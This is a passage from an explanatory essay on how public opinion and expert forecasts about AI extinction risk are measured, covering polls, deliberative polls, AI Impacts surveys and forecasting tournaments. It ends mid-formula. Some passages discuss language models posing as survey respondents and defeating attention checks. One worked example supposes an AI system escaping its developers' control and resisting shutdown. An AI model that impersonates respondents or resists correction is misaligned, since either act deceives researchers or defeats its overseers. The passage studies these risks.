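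The preference for safety was consistent across the workplace, policing and warfare, which is some evidence that people weren't just reacting to one vivid example. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international over national regulation, Chinese respondents favoured national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

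Lundgren and Tallberg define preferences as comparisons stable enough to guide decisions, but they questioned each person only once, so they couldn't test whether the answers were that stable. They expect people's views to change as AI affects their lives. Their proposals also don't mention extinction or later generations, and a person could want safer AI in police work without having an opinion about the year 2200.

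### Fear of extinction and nearer harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about those harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

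Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. In every case, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But rating scales don't make people choose, so the critics could still be right about what happens when legislators with limited time and money decide which problem to tackle. An experiment in which people divided a fixed budget between the two problems would test that.

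In polls, people also worry more about familiar kinds of harm. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI systems harming humanity on their own. In the October survey that asked about several risks, more people saw a high risk of losing the ability to make their own decisions than of extinction.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of an article matters as much as its content. Most of their 815 American participants read neutral articles about AI that either used human terms, such as saying that AI models "think", or described the same systems as patterns and algorithms. The wording made little or no difference to participants' views.

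Another 97 people read excerpts warning of catastrophe. Afterwards, they thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and it was unclear whether their views on humans losing control of AI did. The safety testing result is less certain because participants answered different questions about it before and after reading, and the second set may have drawn more pessimistic answers.

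So a single reading session can change people's general feeling about AI, which makes it plausible that the September news affected some poll results. But this experiment doesn't show how long such changes last.

### Answers written by AI

Many of these studies recruited people through online panels, which pay members a small sum for each survey. A member can now have an AI model fill in the questionnaire, and one person can run many accounts. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described a program he built that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated respondents.

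The checks fail to catch language models because they were designed to catch people who don't read the questions. Lundgren and Tallberg, for example, listed eleven news sources and told respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Hurried people miss an instruction like that, but a language model processes the whole question.

Older automated programs answered at random, which pulled results towards an even split, but language models give coherent answers that can push a result in one direction. Suppose that 48% of real people favour a pause, and that a tenth of the completed questionnaires come from AI models, 80% of which choose the pause. The poll will then report majority support, at 51%. The published margin of error won't include this distortion, because it covers only random sampling error. The models' answers could also reflect how their makers trained them to talk about AI.

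AI-written answers would also undermine the tests for real preferences. A model can keep an invented respondent's rankings consistent from month to month and across question formats, and can generate higher offers of money to save more lives. Contaminated data could therefore look more stable and more sensitive to scope than any data yet collected from real people.

Some polls are better protected. AP-NORC and Annenberg select their panel members at random, so outsiders can't sign up in bulk, although a member could still let an AI model answer. In May 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call landlines and mobile phones, which makes this kind of cheating much harder.

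The direction of concern would hold even if AI had written many of the survey answers. If a fifth of the answers in AP-NORC's survey came from AI and all of those said "too fast", which is implausible, real people would still have chosen "too fast" over "too slow" by 55% to 10%. Politico's result on a pause is much more fragile. If a fifth of its answers came from AI and all of those favoured a pause, only 35% of real people would have favoured one, while 39% would have wanted development to continue.

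## Whether information and deliberation produce firmer views

Most pollsters ask people for their views without first giving them more information. If people often form a preference only when someone asks for it, a researcher could first give them facts, time and someone to argue with. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare eliciting preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the researcher helps build something new, and can do so well or badly, instead of trying to uncover something without disturbing it. They therefore propose a "building code" for preferences, which describes common faults in the process and ways to avoid them.

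### Applying the building code

Ines, another hypothetical respondent, has to decide whether she supports a three-year pause in advanced AI to protect people born after 2100. A researcher who followed the main steps of the code would do roughly this:

1. Have Ines say what she cares about before she sees any policy, then compare the pause with alternatives such as safety standards, licensing and no new rules. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote Payne and colleagues' warning that people may "try to solve the wrong problem", with aims they would not consider the most important on reflection.
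2. Describe the consequences and check that she understands them. She needs to know what the pause would delay, whether China would join, and how likely a catastrophe is with and without it. Experts disagree about that likelihood, so she should answer once for a high estimate and once for a low one.
3. Make her weigh gains against losses, instead of choosing by whichever feature matters most to her.
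4. Ask for her answer in more than one way, for example with a choice and a matching question, and let her resolve any conflict.
5. Find out what produced the answer. Did she believe the description? Did she picture her grandchildren or strangers? Would she answer differently if the pause saved a tenth as many people?

Weighing gains against losses takes practice. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure in which people learn the technique and apply it to a familiar decision before turning to the real problem. Two managers of oyster habitat tried it, and their answers did not seem to show the tendency that distorted choices in the road safety study, which was to go by the most important feature alone. However, only two people took part, and they knew their subject far better than most people know AI.

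Telling people about the alternatives may not be enough. Payne and Schkade, with two other researchers, asked people how much they would pay for five environmental programmes, in random order. Although everyone knew from the start that there would be five, they offered much more for a programme when it came first. The first programme also affected later offers, and people would pay more for clean air, birds and salmon if they had started with oil spills than if they had started with wolves. Oil spills ranked highest however the researchers asked, so people's ranking was again firmer than their prices. Ines should probably value something else before she values the pause, and the researcher should vary what that is.

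Payne and colleagues add that the way to elicit preferences depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to predict a referendum should leave in the faults in judgment that voters will have when they vote. A researcher who wants to advise a legislature on what people would support after careful thought should try to remove them.

Following the code doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If two careful researchers each took Ines through these steps and she reached opposite conclusions, both views would be well constructed, and we would have no reason to call either one the preference she had all along.

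### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* in the 1980s. Its aim, according to Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, is to reveal what a representative group of the public would think about an issue if they had the time and resources to consider it. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe one such poll about AI chatbots, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, held with Stanford University in October 2023. It went as follows:

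1. *Sampling.* The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third expressed interest in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned another 1,502 to a control group that would only answer surveys.
2. *Briefing.* Participants received background material on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against. An advisory committee vetted it.
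3. *Small groups.* Over a weekend, 1,545 people discussed the proposals by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet people to talk and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
4. *Questions to experts.* Each group agreed on questions, which panels of competing experts answered in front of everyone.
5. *Second survey.* Participants answered the original questions again, individually, and so did 1,108 members of the control group.

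The control group shows how opinion would have changed without the event. If support for a proposal rises by nine points among participants and by four points among controls, the event can account for only five of the nine.

Comparing participants with a control group works best when the two groups are alike. In the 2023 forum, 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey. A weekend of discussion takes more effort than a questionnaire, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than the controls, even though both groups had expressed interest.

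A *citizens' assembly* is usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations together. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 answered a survey, 177 of those were willing to attend for four days, and 40 took part. People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who answered the survey but 6.8% of the volunteers. The organisers adjusted the final draw to correct such gaps, and the right's share rose to 8.1%, or three people.

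### Deliberations about AI

After the 2023 forum, more participants in every country thought that AI had a positive impact:

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These figures are not adjusted for any change in the control group. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, so participants hadn't heard only good news. The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose, from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some of the new optimism may have come from using the product rather than discussing it.

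Chang and colleagues point out that unchanged opinions are informative too, because people kept them after hearing opposing arguments. That is a fair point about the group's average, if not about each individual.

Other deliberations have mostly been about everyday uses of AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues in which people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about particular cases. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* reports on a national deliberative poll in which 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the final survey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with 1,033 controls.

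The newest events follow the same pattern. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about work, health care and housing, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. A month later, 503 people in India and the United States considered AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if users had safeguards such as the right to approve actions before the agent completed them. In spring 2026, 99 stakeholders, rather than a sample of the public, attended a one-day assembly described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

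None of these events centred on extinction or on people not yet born, though the Swiss assembly came closest. In the survey before it, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the assembly called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. But its 20 proposals covered the role of the state, education, work, traceability and responsible practices.

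### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Researchers in Japan led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo have tried representing future generations in deliberations, an approach they call *Future Design*. Some participants take the role of people living decades from now and argue for those people's interests, while the others speak for themselves.

In *Negotiating with the Future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in a laboratory. Groups of three chose between a smaller payment and a larger one that reduced what the next group could earn. The smaller payment was chosen by 28% of ordinary groups, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to represent later groups.

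The representative may not have changed anyone's mind. Suppose each person independently favours the smaller payment with probability q, and the majority decides. The group then chooses it with probability

3q² − 2q³

which is 28% when q is about 0.35. Now let one member always vote for the smaller payment. The group chooses it unless both of the others object, so the probability is

1 − (1 − 0.35)² = 0.58

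That nearly matches the experiment's result without any change in what the other two wanted. The real groups talked before deciding, so some members may have been persuaded. A researcher could check this by asking each member privately, after the roles had ended, which payment they preferred.

Residents of Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, used the method for real policies in 2015. Some groups planned as present residents and others as residents of 2060, and then the groups negotiated. Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2019) found that more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the groups speaking for 2060. Participants may well have wanted the position they had spent hours defending to win, whatever they thought of it privately. Still, the exercise produced proposals that the present-day groups had not put forward, which an ordinary survey can't do.

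Extinction causes an extra problem for Future Design. A participant who speaks as a resident of 2150 assumes that humanity survived, so she can complain about tyranny or a ruined economy but not about never being born. An organiser could tell her to represent somebody who may never exist, but people with person-affecting and impersonal views disagree about whether possible people should be represented at all.

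### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard event in March 2026 did deal with extinction, and the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70% after it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book under discussion and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

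The median makes the shift look larger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range of probabilities both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Random error could easily explain 35 changed answers, but it would be very unlikely to move so many in the same direction, so something about the evening probably raised people's estimates.

People who said they had known little about the subject moved the most:

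| Prior familiarity | Number of people | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers had the most to learn, so we would expect this if people were responding to new arguments. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the talk, and people whom the talk surprised might have remembered knowing less than they did. The fall among experts is based on two people.

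We can't generalize the results to the public because the participants chose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction, and half of them already put the risk at about 50% or higher. A random sample might have been harder to persuade, or easier because fewer of its members would have heard the arguments before. Also, 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey could not be matched to a second one, and unconvinced people may have been more likely to leave without answering.

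Without a control group, we also can't tell what changed people's estimates. They may have responded to the arguments, the mood of the room, or the feeling that a higher number was expected. The organisers could have created a control group by taking more ticket requests than there were seats, drawing the audience by lot and surveying the people who missed out. To isolate the effect of the arguments, they would also have needed a second audience that heard an equally good speaker argue that the risk is small. If that audience's estimates had fallen by six points, the Harvard result would mainly show that people move towards the view of the last speaker they heard.

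*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* treats a rise in confidence as further evidence that people updated their beliefs. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and confidence rose most among people who knew little beforehand. But effective propaganda would have the same result, and confidence was a poor guide to stability in the noise experiments. The probability question also measured a belief, not what people would give up for those born after 2100.

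### Do the changes last?

Deliberated views could be better evidence than ordinary poll answers because the people who hold them have heard both sides, and because people are less likely to abandon a view after hearing an argument they have already considered. Researchers can test the second reason by asking the same people again months later.

In a hypothetical deliberative poll, support for an AI pause among participants rises from 45% before the event to 60% just after it, then falls to 52% six months later. In the control group, it goes from 45% to 46% and then 47%. The event's effect was 14 points at first and 5 points after six months, so about a third of it remained. But a lasting change in the average doesn't mean that individuals hold firmer views. If they do, the correlation between individuals' answers in the second and third surveys should be higher among participants than among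 controls.

The best long follow-up concerns elections rather than AI. In 2019, 523 American voters took part in America in One Room, a deliberative poll on national issues. Fishkin and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), compared them with a control group about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attributed these differences to a lasting increase in political engagement, but people can stay interested in politics while forgetting why they changed their minds about a particular tax. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, examine more directly whether people's considered judgements influence their voting.

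The views on AI that people form in a deliberation may fade. In the job-offer experiments, the shift that came with making a choice disappeared within a week, and participants in a deliberation also go home to the same friends and news sources as before. This seems to matter little if a legislature wants advice, because forgetting an argument doesn't refute it, and people's views were better informed while they remembered the evidence. But it does matter if the legislature wants to know whether voters will still support a costly AI law in five years.

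### Would other information lead to the same views?

If deliberation brings out values that people already have, groups who learn about an issue in different ways should reach similar views. An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues comes close to testing this. They took proposals from four deliberative polls, including the American part of the 2023 chatbot forum, and had 4,088 Americans each discuss them with one of six AI language models. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

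Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, both on questions about American politics and on questions about chatbots. A control group that chatted with the same models about travel showed no such pattern, so the content of the discussion seems to have mattered. The six models had very similar effects.

This correlation between changes in average opinion is encouraging evidence of convergence, because a weekend with strangers and ten minutes with a chatbot have little in common except the arguments. But it isn't conclusive. The models were probably trained on much the same public debate that informed the people who wrote the briefings, so both groups may have heard the same selection of arguments. The groups could also have ended up with different levels of support, even though the changes in their opinions were correlated.

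The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but didn't change significantly in the AI conversations. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* presents deliberative polling as a picture of what everyone would think under good conditions. Opponents who listen to each other may well find common ground, but they may also give way to be polite, or because their group happened to include a persuasive person.

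Researchers can check for this if they assign people to small groups at random. Suppose 60% of all participants support a pause after deliberating in groups of ten. If group members hadn't influenced one another, chance alone would give the groups' levels of support a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.15

so about two-thirds of groups would fall between 45% and 75%. If many groups ended up near 0% or 100% instead, people's final views would depend heavily on whom they had sat with.

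Deliberations on similar questions can move opinion in opposite directions. After the 2023 forum, more people in all four countries thought that AI chatbots would make people feel less lonely, although the rise in Brazil was tiny. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that a nearly identical claim lost support in a deliberation about AI agents. The participants, the product and the briefing may all have differed, so we can't tell which was responsible. An organiser could test the effect of the briefing by randomly giving half the participants material written by an AI company and the other half material written by campaigners for a pause. If support for a pause started at 40% in one half and 65% in the other but ended at 52% and 55%, the discussion would have removed most of the difference. If the gap stayed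 at 25 points, the result would have depended on who wrote the briefing.

### Who chooses the information

Critics object that organisers can steer a deliberation by choosing what people read. The objection has some force for deliberations about AI because companies have paid for or helped to run several of them. Meta selected the countries for the 2023 forum, and participants liked AI more afterwards. It also took part in the November 2025 forum, with Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere.

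Organisers reply that they let outsiders check the material. Reviewers for the 2025 forum included academics, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, and some of them also answered participants' questions. Participants can ask about what the briefing left out. People who answer an ordinary poll have also relied on information that somebody selected, usually a news editor or a social media company, without a committee's supervision.

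These replies work well against the charge that briefings contain false or one-sided statements, but less well against objections to the choice of topic. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought that companies shouldn't build such agents at all could read an accurate briefing and still not be asked for her view. The Swiss assembly avoided this by having its members choose the issues, which is slower but stops the organisers from setting the agenda.

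Organisers of a deliberation on extinction would also have to decide how to balance expert testimony. Giving equal time to an expert who puts the risk at 20% and one who puts it at one in a million would suggest that experts are evenly divided. Giving time in proportion to the number of experts on each side would require an agreed list of experts. Since neither rule is neutral, organisers could run the same deliberation under each and publish both results together.

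## What expert judgements add

An organiser choosing speakers for a deliberation about extinction needs to know what each speaker is an expert in. An AI researcher may understand well how models learn but have no special insight into how much future people matter. Knowledge of AI is most relevant to likelihood, the only one of the four judgements in the pause question that is purely a forecast.

### When researchers expect powerful AI

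AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these surveys, from autumn 2023. That survey reached 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year.

Grace and colleagues asked experts when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take for the chance to be that high. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability at each. The 50% point was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who named probabilities. Perhaps the list of periods made 50 years seem like a reasonable wait to some people. Grace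 and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and reported 2047 as the year when the chance reaches 50%.

Analysts also make choices when they turn many people's answers into one date. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose one researcher is certain that powerful AI will take 10 years, another 20 and another 90. The average of their dates is 40 years away, but averaging their probabilities gives a two in three chance of powerful AI within 20 years.

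Changing "every task" to "every occupation" made a larger difference. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the newest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026:

| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do better and more cheaply | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

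An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations, but they suggest several possible causes. People were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. Those answering about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought machines would take over last. Some may also have pictured employers replacing everyone, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

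"Researchers expect AI to overtake humans by 2042" is therefore a fair summary of the answers to one question, but it poorly represents researchers' expectations as a whole. The trend is more informative because each survey used nearly the same wording. The forecast date for tasks barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to about 2060, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two surveys.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

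In 2023, different groups of researchers gave the probability that one of three things would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

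Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes together. Yet researchers gave it higher figures in both 2022 and 2023, and a rough calculation suggests that chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in 2023. Naming a mechanism in the question may make the disaster easier to imagine. These differences are tiny compared with the change in the public's median estimate, which fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the format changed and examples were added. Grace and colleagues think expertise and training in numbers might protect researchers from so large an effect, but they didn't test this.

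The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, which could leave later generations alive in a world they don't control. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% and disempowerment at 9% would give the same answer, 10%, as one who puts extinction at 9% and disempowerment at 1%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines reduced the result to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

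The median for the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Across all versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had answered below 10% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, perhaps to 5%.

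Disagreement among researchers matters more than the exact median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is a slight overstatement, since most respondents put the risk above one in a billion. But a legislator can't treat the median of 10% as what "the experts" think when their answers vary this much.

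Some experts also reject the task of estimating AI risk. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to estimate it, a view that an average of the percentages would leave out.

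The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% of those it invited in 2024. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias from traits such as career stage or region, but it can't show whether people worried about AI were more likely to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the concern that people who go into AI research may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. According to Portfolio, the newest survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

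Words like "catastrophe" need the same care as "extinction". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030. But the panel's definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack might cause without killing anyone, so its figures don't contradict much lower estimates of extinction risk over a much longer period.

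### A tournament between two kinds of forecaster

AI researchers know the subject but have no record of forecasting well. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought subject experts together with superforecasters, who have forecast short-run questions with unusual accuracy. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. They first forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and revised their answers. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

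The domain experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Four months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

This disagreement is a reason to doubt that deliberation will produce agreement about AI risk. These people had far more time than the members of a citizens' assembly, and a reason to take opposing arguments seriously. They may have started from very different ideas of how often new technologies bring disaster, which no single argument about AI would change. Selection probably contributed as well. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to spend their careers studying that danger, so some experts may have entered the field because their estimates were already high.

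The Forecasting Research Institute followed up with 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. A "concerned" group put it at 20%, and a "skeptical" group at 0.12%. Together, the groups looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

It is hard to find a good crux, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Imagine that a concerned forecaster sees a 25% chance that, by 2030, an AI system will escape its developers' control and resist attempts to shut it down. If that happens, her estimate will rise from 20% to 35%. Then if it doesn't happen, her estimate has to fall to 15%, because

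0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%

A skeptic gives the same event a 2% chance. His risk estimate of 0.12% would rise to 1% if the event happened and fall to about 0.10% if it didn't. Both think the event probably won't happen. If they are right, their estimates in 2030 will be 15% and about 0.10%, almost as far apart as before.

### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, on subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI.

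Forecasters did especially badly on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

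Later forecasts have been little more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts underestimated progress less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

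Researchers also did badly on mathematics. In the 2023 survey, they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, within 27 years. Todd reports that the median date in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026. That alone wouldn't refute an even chance by 2054, because the same forecasters may have allowed for a small chance of success much sooner. But the misses on mathematics, programming and revenue were nearly all in the same direction, which is strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated the pace of progress.

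Should we then trust the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%? The record gives a reason to move in that direction, though not very far. An extinction forecast depends on much more than the speed of progress. Suppose that a superforecaster and an expert each reach their estimates by multiplying three probabilities:

| | Superforecaster | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people arrives by 2100 | 40% | 80% |
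| People lose control of it, if it arrives | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone dies, if people lose control | 10% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% | 3.2% |

Suppose also that rapid progress persuades both that such AI is certain to arrive. The superforecaster's estimate rises to 1% and the expert's to 4%. The superforecaster made the larger mistake about progress and should change his mind more, but the expert's estimate is still four times as high. Scores on mathematics tests have hardly any bearing on the two rows that now account for the difference.

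The misses are also not fully independent. A forecaster who underestimates how fast models are improving will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together, so asking twenty such questions comes close to testing one belief twenty times. Forecasters have done better on the effects of AI than on its abilities. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Extinction would be an effect, so a record of underestimating test scores is an uncertain guide to the accuracy of extinction forecasts.

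Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a survey of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast for the score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents who expected powerful AI soon did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it much later, so their scores can't show which group is right about 2100.

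Even the year 2100 won't settle the matter. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives, both groups will have thought that the likely outcome. The experts gave survival of the risk from AI a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by only

99.62 / 97 = 1.03

Someone who first thought the two groups equally likely to be right would be about 51% confident in the superforecasters by the end of the century. Better evidence will have to come from what we can observe during the century, such as how often AI systems evade control and whether people manage to correct them.

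### When a share becomes a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025, has also underestimated progress. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, a model reached 33% on one recent set of the test's problems.

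Another of the panel's results shows how a forecast's meaning can change between the questionnaire and the summary. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

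The panellists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. This method is sensible because "rapid progress" has no exact definition, whereas the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well.

A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, however. Two panellists, Jonas and Kira, might both expect 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" on average. Jonas is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% will choose "rapid", so he sees no chance that most of the panel will. Kira thinks there is a 30% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose it, and a 70% chance that nobody will, so she sees a 30% chance of a majority. She might even answer 0% if she thinks the question is about the most likely vote. Nobody can infer these probabilities from the panellists'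 answers alone.

Critics pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report the next month. The corrected report states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say that rapid progress best matches events. Critics also objected that the lowest option, the "slow" scenario, still involved a lot of progress. A member of the institute replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match. That reply is fair as long as readers remember that a vote for "slow" might come from someone who expects hardly any progress.

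### Forecasts and values in the same answer

Researchers' policy views involve values as well as forecasts. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Some of this disagreement must come from different forecasts, for instance about whether a slower pace would give safety research time to catch up. But two researchers who both put the risk at 10% could still disagree because one gives more weight to patients who need new medicines and the other to people not yet born.

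Questions about concern have the same problem. In the 2024 survey, 83% of researchers thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals. Grace and colleagues say that people answering the similar question in 2023 may have called something concerning because it would be disastrous, because it was likely, or both. A legislator could reasonably defer to researchers on the likelihood, but she would need a different reason to adopt their view of how to balance present patients against future generations.

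### What economists agree on

Economists who study long-term policy have a better claim to expertise about future generations, because their work requires them to choose a *social discount rate*, the rate at which a government should discount future benefits. In 2018, Moritz Drupp and three colleagues published a survey of more than 200 experts on the subject. The median recommendation was 2% a year, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. At 2%, a benefit worth $100 in a century is worth about $14 today.

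The standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, combines a forecast with two further judgements:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth

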